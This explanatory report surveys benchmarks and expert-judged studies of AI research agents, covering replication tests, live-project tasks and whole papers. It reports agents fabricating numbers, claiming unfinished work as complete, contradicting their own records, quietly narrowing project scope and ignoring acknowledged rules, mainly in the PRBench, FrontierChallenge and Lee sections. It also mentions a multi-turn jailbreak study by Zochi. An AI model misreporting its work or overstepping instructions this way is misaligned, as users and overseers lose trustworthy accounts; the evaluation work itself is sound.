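where rᵢ is the hidden-test reward of the agent's best submission by validation score during a given interval, Δtᵢ is the length of that interval and T is the total time. This favours early success. An agent that reaches 0.5 after two hours and then stops improving gets 0.46, while one that reaches 0.7 after 12 hours gets only 0.35. A company that pays for computing by the hour might prefer the first agent, but for most research the second has done better work.

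The ranking depended on the length of the test. GPT-6 Astra often began with a strong solution and led for about the first three hours, then Claude Fable 5.1 began to do better. By hour 22, Fable 5.1 was narrowly ahead on AUARC too. The agents continued to improve throughout the 24 hours, so the limit that RE-Bench found in older agents no longer seems to apply, at least on tasks of this kind. Across models, the number of submissions had a weak negative correlation with the score (−0.26).

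Bespoke Labs also estimated how often the agents were only tuning, which means adjusting the settings of an existing method without adding anything new or fixing a real problem. An AI model classified 200 rounds of work for each system and labeled 55.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's rounds as only tuning, compared with 27.5% of GPT-6 Astra's and 7.0% of Fable 5.1's. Some of the difference may come from working habits, since the Claude models sometimes tried out settings privately before submitting.

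In the most informative experiment, Bespoke Labs condensed what agents had learned during long runs into a single sentence and gave that sentence to a model as a hint. The model had 200 turns, far fewer than in a full run. The table shows average hidden-test rewards on 22 tasks.

| Run | Claude Opus 5 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 turns without a hint | 0.441 | 0.403 |
| 200 turns with a hint | 0.547 | 0.447 |
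| Full run without a hint | 0.592 | 0.449 |

With one sentence of guidance, Opus 5 made about 70% of the improvement it would otherwise have made in the rest of the run, and Muse Spark made nearly all of its own. Much of a day's search seems to have gone into finding a direction worth taking. The agents found that direction themselves in the full runs, but only because they could see from a score which attempts had worked.

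The Research Entrance Exam, from November 2026, gave agents 100 problems, a working starter solution for each, and up to 12 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%, mostly by adapting or combining known methods. With only 100 problems, chance could easily explain the gap between the two models, but not their success against the experts.

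Combining known methods is a large part of ordinary research, so these results are good evidence that agents can do technical work at an expert level. They are weaker evidence that an agent could start a project, because someone had already found a problem with room for improvement, written a working solution and decided what would count as better.

### Disagreement about what the results show

Some people consider a famous open problem the strongest available test of research ability. Nobody can have trained a model on the answer, experts have tried and failed, and a checker leaves little room to dispute the result. Williams quotes Tao as saying that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure that a solution requires a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate fields. The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky called the hypothesis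 the obvious warning sign for dangerously advanced AI.

The achievement also seems exceptional when compared with earlier forecasts. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Neither Tao nor the forecasters had a reason to play down the difficulty afterwards.

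Sceptics reply that people supplied the question, the measure of success and often the starting point. Kirgis and colleagues classify most tests of AI research as tasks where the AI tries to improve a fixed, narrow measure, which leaves out the open-ended parts of a project. Williams considers the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Agents still fail at research projects without a fixed score, which fits this view.

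As sceptics rightly point out, people chose the question in every one of these cases, but most human research also starts from a question that someone else chose. Doctoral students often get their problem from a supervisor, and a mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis would not lose credit because Riemann posed it. Someone who only solves other people's problems can be an excellent researcher, although a field where everyone did this would soon run out of problems.

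The objection about the starting point is strongest for the Research Entrance Exam, where the agents began with a working solution. It also applies to some extent to the Riemann hypothesis, because of Alpöge's guidance. It is weak for the hundreds of results that came from one prompt to one agent. In the Navier–Stokes case, people supplied the official statements and earlier mathematicians had shown that the force mattered, but the agents still had to find a flow that breaks down and prove that it does.

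Some of these successes also took more than hill-climbing. An agent that speeds up a program can see its score rise with each improvement, but an agent trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis has no score to show that it is getting closer to a proof, so it or its human partner has to judge which partial results are promising. Sceptics consider choosing between strategies without such a signal to be one of the abilities that agents lack. The agents' success suggests that they have at least some of this ability in mathematics, where they can test each step and lose almost nothing by discarding a failed argument.

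The supplied measure of success causes a different problem, because mathematicians want more from a proof than certainty that the result is true. *ChatGPT踢到铁板了！能破解千禧数学难题，但论文复现率低至13.98%？* (允中, 2026) reports on an open letter from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The medallists accept that language models can now solve major problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using those problems as benchmarks.

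The Riemann proof shows why they might object. Williams estimates that its Lean code is longer than all the Lean that people have ever written, and Alpöge has not released a readable version. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it unreadable. The proof is correct, but mathematicians don't yet know whether it contains the kind of new idea that Tao expected. They are also checking a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI. If it holds up, the problem could be solved by human methods too.

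Experts can later come to understand a proof that was unreadable at first. A month before the full proof, AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about where the zeros can lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering". A checker could confirm that the proof was correct, but experts had to work out why it mattered.

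## Redoing published studies and joining ongoing projects

Outside mathematics and programming, researchers can rarely write a program that confirms a new result, but they can check whether an agent reproduces a published one. Tests of this kind differ in how much of a published study the agent has to redo.

Suppose the biologist has published the clover study and put the bee counts and the analysis program online. An agent could run the program and check that it produces the paper's numbers. Or it could ignore the program and rebuild the analysis from the paper's description. If the testers hid the paper and gave the agent only the counts and the question, it would have to find the biologist's result itself. An agent could also join the project before the paper is written, when the biologist is halfway through the work, has dozens of files from earlier attempts, and asks for one thing, such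 as a fix to the program that draws the charts.

### Rerunning supplied code

CORE-Bench, from 2024, tests whether agents can rerun a study's own code. An agent receives the code and data from a paper in computer science, social science or medicine. It has to install the required software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The best agent at first scored about 20%. In December 2025 the benchmark's makers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%.

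A week earlier they had reported 42% for the same model, using their own harness, CORE-Agent. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini told them the model did much better in Claude Code, and they confirmed a score of 78%. Correcting their own grading added the remaining 17 points.

To allow for rounding and random variation, the makers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval. For three runs, the usual formula for this interval is

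mean ± 4.97 × s

where s is the standard deviation of the three results. If all three runs give exactly the same number, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, so an answer that differs only in the last decimal place counts as wrong. Other questions were ambiguous, and the grading failed reasonable readings of them. The makers marked Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct and dropped a ninth task because its dataset is no longer online.

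These mistakes were hard to notice while agents were failing most tasks for ordinary reasons. The makers concluded that the last tasks left unsolved in a benchmark are often unsolved because the grading is wrong. A low score on a newer benchmark may therefore be partly due to correct work that was marked wrong and that nobody has checked yet.

The effect of the harness is harder to explain, since the older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten percentage points lower in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent. The benchmark's makers suspect that Anthropic tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, but they aren't sure. "Solved" also applies only to fairly easy reruns, because the makers left out code that took more than 45 minutes to run and asked for only some of each paper's results.

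### Rebuilding a study from its paper

PaperBench (2025) made agents write the code themselves. *NatureBench* (2026) describes PaperBench's task as reconstructing machine-learning papers from scratch, with rubrics that draw on advice from the papers' authors. PaperBench has only 20 papers, and *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmarks like it mostly use papers from around 2024, which current models may well have trained on.

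Scores on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper version of PaperBench, are now near the maximum. The developers of Qwen3.8-Max reported 93.0%. But as *ARE-bench* notes, this version grades the code without checking whether it runs or reproduces the paper's results. In *PRBench* (2026), where agents had to reproduce the numerical results of physics papers, the best score was 34% and no agent reproduced a paper completely. Some agents submitted plausible numbers they had not computed.

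*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu et al., 2026) uses one key experiment from each of 93 papers, in areas from antenna design to computational chemistry and robotics. The agent gets the paper, a description of the results it must produce, and the simulation software that specialists in the field use. Time limits range from four hours to three days, with a median of seven hours.

The agent submits a package with one script that should run the whole experiment. The evaluators then delete everything the agent's own runs produced, start a fresh copy of the environment without internet access, run the script, and grade only its output. The agent can read the paper's results and could easily copy them, but a copied number gets little credit without simulation records to support it.

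The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, earned 59.1% of the available marks on average. It scored above 90%, which counted as a full reproduction, on 13 of the 93 experiments (14.0%). On 71 of the experiments, none of the ten agents scored that high.

Agents were weakest at the last stage, validation, which means processing the output and showing that it supports the paper's claim. They averaged 43% on it, compared with 63% for setting up the scientific model and 62% for running it. On one task about a component that guides light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulation but only 41.9% for validation.

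Scores also varied by field, from an average of 34% for radio filters to 84% for computational materials science. Experts had built a working solution for every task, so the tasks are possible, but there is no human baseline for how often a specialist would succeed with only the paper and the same time limit.

*BixBench3* (Koch, 2026) contains 20 tasks, each taken from a published study in computational biology. The agent receives the raw data, a research objective and general instructions about methods, rather than the paper itself. It must produce 4 to 14 files of results, such as a table of genes that are more active in one group of cells than another, and a program compares each file with the published version. The datasets range from 7 to 241 gigabytes, and an average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

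When Edison Scientific launched *BixBench3* (2026) in August 2026, the best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the files in an average task. Three models have since passed 50%, and Gemini 4 Argon leads the leaderboard with 52.3%. Progress has been slower than on many other benchmarks, although the leading score came about seven weeks after the launch.

Koch reports average scores of 0.36 on tasks with less than 100 gigabytes of data and 0.10 on larger ones. The average of about 0.32 over all tasks and models implies that only about three tasks were in the larger group, so something other than data size could explain their lower scores.

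The evidence that long analyses are harder is also mixed. Files that agents made in one step, directly from the raw data, scored 0.30, while those that required three or more steps scored 0.24. But one-step and two-step files together averaged 0.36, so the two-step files must have averaged a little over 0.4. If errors had simply accumulated with each step, the two-step files would have scored lower than the one-step files.

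### Reaching a hidden paper's findings

*ResearchClawBench* hides the paper from the agents, as the biologist's testers would. Its 40 tasks cover ten fields, including astronomy, chemistry and neuroscience. The best agent averaged 21.5 points, well below the 50 given for matching the paper. Taking the highest score among the seven agents on each task raises the average to only 24.6, so the agents mostly struggled with the same tasks. These results come from models released before the summer of 2026.

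*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 tasks that 42 physicists wrote from their own research. The original projects took about 270 days on average. An agent gets a short brief, like one a professor might give at the start of a project, that doesn't specify a method. It has up to ten hours to read the literature, do the research and write a paper. To pass, its numbers must match the physicist's, and its work must meet every requirement the physicist considered essential. An AI reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges whether the work meets those requirements.

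Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46 of its 168 attempts (27.4%), the highest pass rate of the 22 models. It got the numbers right in about 77 attempts, but about 31 of those failed because of the research or the paper behind the numbers. Checking only the numbers would have given a pass rate of 45.8%.

Opus 5.5 attempted each task three times and passed at least once on 44.6% of tasks. If its average pass rate of 27.4% had applied equally to every task, it would have passed at least once on 62%. It therefore seems to do some tasks fairly reliably and to have little chance at others, so extra attempts would help less than the average pass rate suggests.

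Physicists read all 168 attempts that GPT-6 Astra made in one round to find out why agents failed. Of the 143 attempts that failed, 48% involved reasoning that wasn't rigorous enough. For example, an agent would check its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check couldn't reveal the mistake. Poor judgment about what mattered, such as which source of error was largest in an experiment, was involved in 34%. (An attempt could fail in several ways.) Gaps in physics knowledge were less common. Reilly and colleagues found something similar in biology, where a model seemed to have the knowledge it needed but failed to apply it without a hint.

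The physicists also found nine attempts that were graded as failures but should have passed. Correcting those grades raised GPT-6 Astra's pass rate in that round from 14.9% to 20.2%, so the original grading missed about a quarter of the model's successes. Nobody has checked the other models' grades this thoroughly.

To test the rubrics, You and colleagues had the AI reviewer grade the physicists' own papers, which were available for 33 tasks. The papers averaged 96.2%, so the standards for the written work are unlikely to be impossibly high, although people who write a rubric from their own paper should do well on it.

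### Set workflows and claims of completion

Other tests take a piece of work from a research project and specify exactly what the agent must deliver. *Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1* (Dillmann, 2026) describes 70 such tasks from working scientists, including fitting models, reconstructing images and calibrating sensors. Contributors proposed 920 tasks, and reviewers rejected many, including ones the newest models could already solve easily. Claude Opus 5 had the best score at launch in August 2026, 30.0%.

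Newer models soon passed that score. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, lists September scores of 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 on its *Terminal-Bench-Science* page. Part of the rise probably comes from how the reviewers chose the tasks. They looked for ones that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly on, so a new model with different weaknesses could score higher without being more capable overall. But a rise of 38 points in about a month is hard to explain without a real improvement.

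The same page scores Claude Fable 5.1 at 40%, while Anthropic reported 52.6%, according to *Anthropic doubles a science benchmark score with Fable 5.1* (Buntz, 2026). Differences in the harness, the budget or the handling of refusals could produce a gap of this size, so small differences between separately published scores mean little.

*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng et al., 2026) tested agents on 97 workflows from chemistry, materials science and biology, and compared what they delivered with what their final messages suggested. In one workflow, the agent receives 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound. It has to measure the gap in each image, calculate how fast the cells moved, compare the treated and untreated groups, and hand in a program, two tables, two plots and a report. A task counts as complete only if every part meets the requirements.

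The two best agents each completed 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%), although the highest average partial score was 87.9 out of 100. On the six electrochemistry and environmental tasks, the best average was 94.9, but no agent completed any of them. All the agents may have overlooked the same kind of detail, or the tasks may have had requirements that even valid work could not meet. CORE-Bench had several such requirements.

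Ten of the models ran in Claude Code and made 970 attempts, of which 849 failed. The agent's last message contained wording that indicated the work was complete in 641 of the failures (75.5%) and in 90.1% of the successes. Only 15% of the roughly 750 attempts that ended with such wording had passed, compared with 12% of all attempts, so the final messages were almost no help in identifying which work was finished.

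Su and colleagues got the 75.5% figure by searching for words that claim completion, not by checking for false statements, so it isn't a rate of deliberate deception. A message that reported a finished analysis but admitted to a missing plot could still count. Many failed submissions were also nearly complete. But the wording appeared in 61.2% of attempts that scored below 50, which were missing far more than one detail.

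### Strengths and risks of a known answer

When the answer is already known, testers can grade many hours of work without judging every decision from scratch. They can also give partial credit, which is useful while agents rarely finish, because it shows where the work goes wrong. Partial credit let PaperBenchX show that validation is agents' weakest stage, not only that agents usually fail.

An agent redoing a published study may be able to find the published answer. The papers that *ResearchClawBench* hides from the agent are public, and the harness it supplies for some models includes web and scholarly search. Eighteen of the tasks in FrontierPhysics come from published papers. Wu and colleagues keep 81 of their 93 tasks private, which protects the rubrics and working solutions, but a model could still train on the original papers. If answers leak, a future score of 60 on *ResearchClawBench*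 would be hard to interpret.

A published answer can also be wrong or only one of several good ones. BixBench3 would penalise an agent for correcting an error in the published data. Koch also had to specify the methods in some detail, because a valid alternative method could produce different files and fail. *NatureBench* avoids part of this problem by scoring agents on how well they solve the original scientific problem, so an agent can match or beat the paper's result with its own method.

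A more basic limitation is that someone has already chosen the question and shown that it has an answer. The biologist didn't know whether any explanation for the missing bees would still hold at the end of the summer, but an agent given the question and the counts can reasonably assume that the counts contain a result worth publishing.

CORE-Bench and PaperBenchX also confirmed that each result was reproducible before including it. This is fair to the agents, but it means they never encounter a paper whose result doesn't hold up, and finding such papers is one of the main reasons to redo a study. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) comes closer to that purpose. Its 39 tasks concern claims from the social and behavioural sciences, and the agent doesn't receive the new data needed to test them.

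### One step of a live project

*ARE-bench*, from November 2026, gives agents tasks from real research projects instead of requiring them to match a published result. Its makers recruited researchers who were using AI agents in their own projects and collected their conversations and files. Each of the 75 tasks starts with a request one of these researchers made, such as repairing a failed training run or restructuring a paper. The agent receives the request, a summary of earlier decisions that still apply, and the project folder as it was when the request was made, including outdated drafts, misleading file names and the remains of failed attempts. The folders contain 41 files on average, and the summaries draw on about ten earlier requests.

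To succeed, the agent must meet every item on a hidden checklist, which averages 15.6 items. Some items come from the request itself and others from earlier decisions or existing files. The makers also drew items from the researcher's later complaints in the original conversation, but only when a competent researcher could have anticipated the complaint at the time of the request.

One request was to fix CylindFormer, a program that matches photographs to three-dimensional scans, which had stopped training properly. Two attempts both got it training again. One met all 20 items on the checklist, while the other met 16 because it had changed how the program aligned coordinates, labelled overlapping regions and measured its own errors. These changes contradicted the reference paper in the folder, so the program no longer implemented the method the researcher was studying.

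GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 66.2% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 56.9%, while the other five models each succeeded in less than 40%. Of GPT-6.1 Sol's 76 failed attempts, 47 missed only one or two items.

The makers then rescored three of the weaker models with a shorter checklist, which covered only the requested deliverables and general professional standards.

| Model | General requirements only | With earlier decisions and existing files |
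|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 69.3% | 40.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 69.3% | 31.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 69.8% | 28.4% |

Part of the fall is automatic, since adding requirements to an all-or-nothing test can only lower the pass rate. The differences between the models are more informative. DeepSeek and Kimi were half a point apart on the general requirements but almost 12 points apart once the project's history counted. The three models could easily have looked equal on a test in a clean folder, where there are no earlier decisions for them to break.

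The results show that an agent can fulfill a request and still harm the project. Kimi K3 met the general requirements in 157 attempts, but in 93 of those it violated an earlier decision or a requirement that came from the existing files. The comparison doesn't measure how much the untidiness itself hurts, because the agents did all the work in the same untidy folders and only the checklist changed between the two columns. Measuring that would require giving agents the same requests in tidied folders.

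Across the seven models, agents did best at preparing data and software, passing an average of 86% of the relevant items. They averaged 71% for writing code, 59% for designing experiments and 57% for running them. An agent can usually tell when an installation has failed because it gets an error message, but it gets no such message when an experiment can't answer the researcher's question.

An AI model graded the checklists, and two others regraded some of the work. The two agreed on 92.8% of items (a kappa of 0.72), but one was much stricter, and in 648 of the 715 disagreements it failed an item that the other passed. The choice of judge could therefore noticeably change the absolute pass rates, although GPT-6.1 Sol came first with every judge.

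*ARE-bench* may be easier than joining a real project in one respect. The summary replaces an average of 36 earlier messages from the researcher, so the agent has to follow the decisions still in force but doesn't have to work out which ones they are.

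## Whole research projects judged by experts

An agent that can complete one step of a researcher's project may still be unable to run a whole project. To test this, evaluators must give the agent an open question, let it do everything from the reading to the write-up, and have qualified people judge the resulting paper. The first such tests relied on conference reviewers.

### Papers sent to blind peer review

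In 2025 Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop on negative and unexpected results at ICLR, the machine-learning conference. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system proposed ideas, searched the literature to see whether they were new, and wrote code for several versions of each experiment. It debugged versions that crashed or produced faulty charts. An AI model chose the most promising of the rest, and the next round of experiments built on it.

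The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of Sakana AI's three AI-generated papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the acceptance threshold, and the other two fell short. Sakana AI withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand.

That paper tested a method for training networks to combine familiar parts in new ways, and reported that the method didn't help. When Yamada and colleagues inspected the code, they found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%, which could make the results unreliable. The reviewers had mainly asked for a clearer motivation and a wider range of experiments.

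This review was also not very hard to pass. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports acceptance rates of 70% for the workshop and 32% for the main conference. If three papers each had a 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. The team's researchers concluded that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

People also chose which manuscripts the reviewers saw. They picked three ideas from about 40, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each. If they ran it five times per idea, for example, the single acceptance came from 15 finished manuscripts. Lu and colleagues reply that without this filtering the system would still have written the same papers, along with others and at greater cost. That is a fair defence of the claim that the system can write a paper that reviewers accept.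 But Yamada and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't set out to measure how often it does, which a laboratory would need to know if it wanted to use the system.

A stronger result came in May 2025, when the main ACL conference, which covers language processing, accepted a paper by the AI system Zochi. Intology's *zochi publishes a paper* gives ACL's acceptance rate for the previous year as 21.3% and places the paper in the top 8.2% of submissions. People gave Zochi only a general topic: new ways to get language models to ignore their safety rules. Zochi decided to spread its attack over several turns of a conversation, then designed and ran the experiments. People made the figures, checked the results and code, fixed the formatting, and wrote the replies to reviewers.

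Peer review is partly random, so an acceptance means little if the developer doesn't report its rejections. Intology says it submitted only one paper, but it doesn't say how many other finished projects it passed over, and an ICLR workshop had already accepted an earlier version of the paper. The topic also had a ready-made measure of success, the share of attacks that worked, which many research questions lack.

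### Two unpublished papers and their authors

In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues published the first two shadow evaluations, based on two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. Those researchers graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

One question was about personas, the stable patterns of behaviour in language models. The agent had to find out whether a persona can be split into separate traits that researchers can control by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The other question was about TabPFN, a type of model that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows. Its predictions can get worse without warning when the new rows differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that would sound when accuracy fell but not after a harmless change, such as a new unit of measurement.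 The alarm also had to use something specific to this type of model.

Each run used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, the harness used to publish the iPhone app. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, a separate budget for graphics processors, its own computer and the open web. It could delegate work to subagents (other copies of the model). A subagent that saw only the finished paper reviewed each draft. The agent could also use three outside AI reviewing tools.

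The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by email and typeset their papers. People patched a bug in OpenClaw that the agents couldn't get around, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a rewrite when the first drafts were almost unreadable. The authors liked the literature reviews and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

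They nevertheless rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, objected that the agent had picked its five traits by hand and measured them badly. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, such as cheerfulness, and then counted cheerful words in the output, so a model could score well by copying vocabulary. Africa did consider one result significant. Training a model to imitate the style of a misbehaving model did not make it misbehave more generally, contrary to what earlier work might suggest.

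### Six days on one question

The TabPFN run began with six different approaches, most of them ways of finding warning signs inside the model. The agent tested its most ambitious idea first, in a small experiment, and dropped it when the result was disappointing. It did the same with the others, and within 14 hours it had rejected all six, with more than 100 hours left. It then committed to a paper about why such an alarm doesn't work, about 40 hours before it had planned to settle on a main finding.

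Much of the work that followed was competent. When four rented machines kept crashing, the agent traced the fault to a missing system folder and fixed it. A test on a second model of the same type seemed to overturn the negative finding, until the agent rechecked the statistics and found a mistake. It sent its draft to AI reviewers ten times, received a "Weak Reject" each time, and revised the paper without changing direction. It submitted the final version two hours before the extended deadline, with 59% of its model credit unspent.

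The paper claimed that no signal from inside the model could beat a general-purpose alarm. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original study, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy", because the failure of a handful of signals doesn't show that all others would fail. Instead of such a signal, the agent recommended a general-purpose alarm that closely resembled published methods. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 with artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 with real ones.

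Nguyen also wrote that, in Nguyen's experience, the signals the agent tried do not work. So the agent may have been right to reject those versions of its ideas after small tests. But the tests couldn't show whether a better version would work, and the agent had plenty of time and money to build one or to think of a seventh approach. Its worst decision was probably to stop looking on the first day.

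### How the agents failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of both runs and found five recurring failures, including poor judgment about what makes research publishable. The agents relied on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and presented the negative results as substantial findings. The agents' own AI reviewers were also too lenient, mostly returning "Weak Reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright.

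The agents also responded to setbacks without much creativity. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts but mixed them with minor complaints, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. The agents usually answered a serious objection by adding a caveat or making a smaller claim. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded them.

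A related failure was ineffective backtracking. The agents reran experiments and corrected details, but never abandoned a whole approach and started again. They could easily have done so by giving the question to a subagent with no record of the earlier attempts. The task may have encouraged this, since it required a paper and did not allow the agents to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

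The unspent budgets were a sign of poor resource awareness. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five and used just over a third of its model credit. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text about people, who work far more slowly.

The last failure was instruction drift, in which the agents gradually stopped following rules they had acknowledged at the start. They ignored limits on exploration time, and only one of them used the paid review it had been given. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

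The boundaries between these failures are debatable. Some coauthors blamed flawed reasoning rather than a lack of creativity, and others thought the agents had become locked into their early beliefs. The reliability of the AI reviewers is also uncertain. The agents' own reviewing subagents never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that verdict too much weight.

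*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports slightly better use of criticism by agents. An AI critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run, and the agents adopted most of them. In every run the criticism changed how the agent measured or compared things. For example, one agent switched to counting false alarms and missed cases in years it had held back for testing. But the criticism never changed the agent's research question.

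### Forecasts and a second model

Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked 12 collaborators what they expected. The median forecast was a 30% chance that the agents would write a paper the authors would rate a weak accept or better. Ten of the 12 correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, such as running experiments too small to be conclusive.

They were too pessimistic about the engineering. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about specific problems expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors, which did not happen. Seven expected selective reporting of results, but in the logs, the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

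To check whether the harness or the model had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent made the opposite mistake with its budget. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Most of the money went on trying different hypotheses, and little was left when the agent began to scale up a promising one. The experiments were again too small and the paper again made no new contribution, although this agent did find and use a dataset with real changes.

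The repeat makes it unlikely that the failures came only from OpenClaw or from Claude. But the repeat was a single run on one of the two questions, and the researchers spent less time adapting Codex to the task.

### Fifteen follow-ups with written standards

Lee and colleagues could test many more projects because, before any agent started, their scientists wrote down what a good paper would need. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. The fields included quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and every project needed only a computer. About half were exploratory and had no single number to improve. The aim of one was to find how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method could tolerate before its answer became wrong.

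An AI model turned each scientist's proposal into detailed instructions and rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits. The agents received the instructions, the original paper, and its code and data. They had internet access, computing power chosen with the scientists' advice, and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it to review its own work, for up to five rounds.

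A paper had to meet three conditions: integrity, completeness and sufficiency. Integrity requires the work to be free of fabrication and unverifiable claims, so in the clover study, a paper that reported counts from 40 pots when the records covered only 25 would fail. A paper submitted without the counts or the analysis program would fail on completeness. Sufficiency means meeting the scientist's own standard for success, so an honest, complete paper would still fail if it compared only two distances from the road when the biologist had asked for four.

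Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects, and none of the 135 submissions met all three conditions. The last column of the table shows how many papers met at least 90% of the sufficiency items.

| Agent | Papers that passed integrity | Integrity items met | Direction-specific items met | Papers close to sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 3 |
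| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 |

The agents differed most clearly on the integrity condition, which 114 submissions failed. In 90 of them the paper didn't match its own code or protocol, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the records, and in 68 the paper claimed work that the agent had not done. Many submissions had several of these faults.

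Only one submission, from GPT-6 Astra, was complete. It also passed the integrity check but did not meet the scientist's standard. Almost all the others lacked required files or records, such as a dated plan written before the final tests. The science was sometimes better than these results suggest. Only 83 submissions missed their scientific targets, so the other 52 seem to have reached theirs and failed for other reasons, such as a faulty method or a weak explanation.

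GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so part of its lead could come from favouring its own papers. Lee and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with scientists' verdicts, but only on papers by three other agents. Favouritism would not explain why none of GPT-6 Astra's papers passed, though.

The researchers then read the logs of 64 runs to find what had gone wrong. In 58 they found weak self-checking, in which the agent accepted a limited check as proof that the work was finished. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four types of model at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs, but based it on the faulty schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported all 41 runs complete, and the agent never noticed the four that were missing.

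In 34 runs the agent failed to backtrack. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol spent a long time improving a new way of modelling the forces between atoms, then acknowledged that the new method needed too much data and did worse than the existing one on all three additional materials. It wrote the paper anyway and described these failures as limitations. In 21 runs the agent reduced the scope of the project without permission, such as by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison.

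These counts may not describe the newest agents well, because the analyses were probably written before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, two of the three best agents on integrity. Lee and colleagues report drawing the 64 runs from 105 submissions by all nine agents, but nine agents with 15 papers each produced 135. Seven agents would have produced 105. In one of the analyses, GPT-5.6 Sol is also described as the only agent to pass integrity, which is no longer true.

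### Why the two studies disagree about honesty

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting in the final papers, while Lee and colleagues found integrity failures in most of theirs. The choice of model can't fully explain this difference, because both studies used Claude Opus 4.8. In *Into the Unknown*, all 15 of the model's papers failed the integrity check, and nine described work the model had not done.

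However, models differ in how often they misreport their work. GPT-6 Astra falsely claimed to have completed work in only one of its 15 papers and never reported numbers that contradicted its records. The honest papers that Kirgis and colleagues found would need little explanation if they had all come from a model like that.

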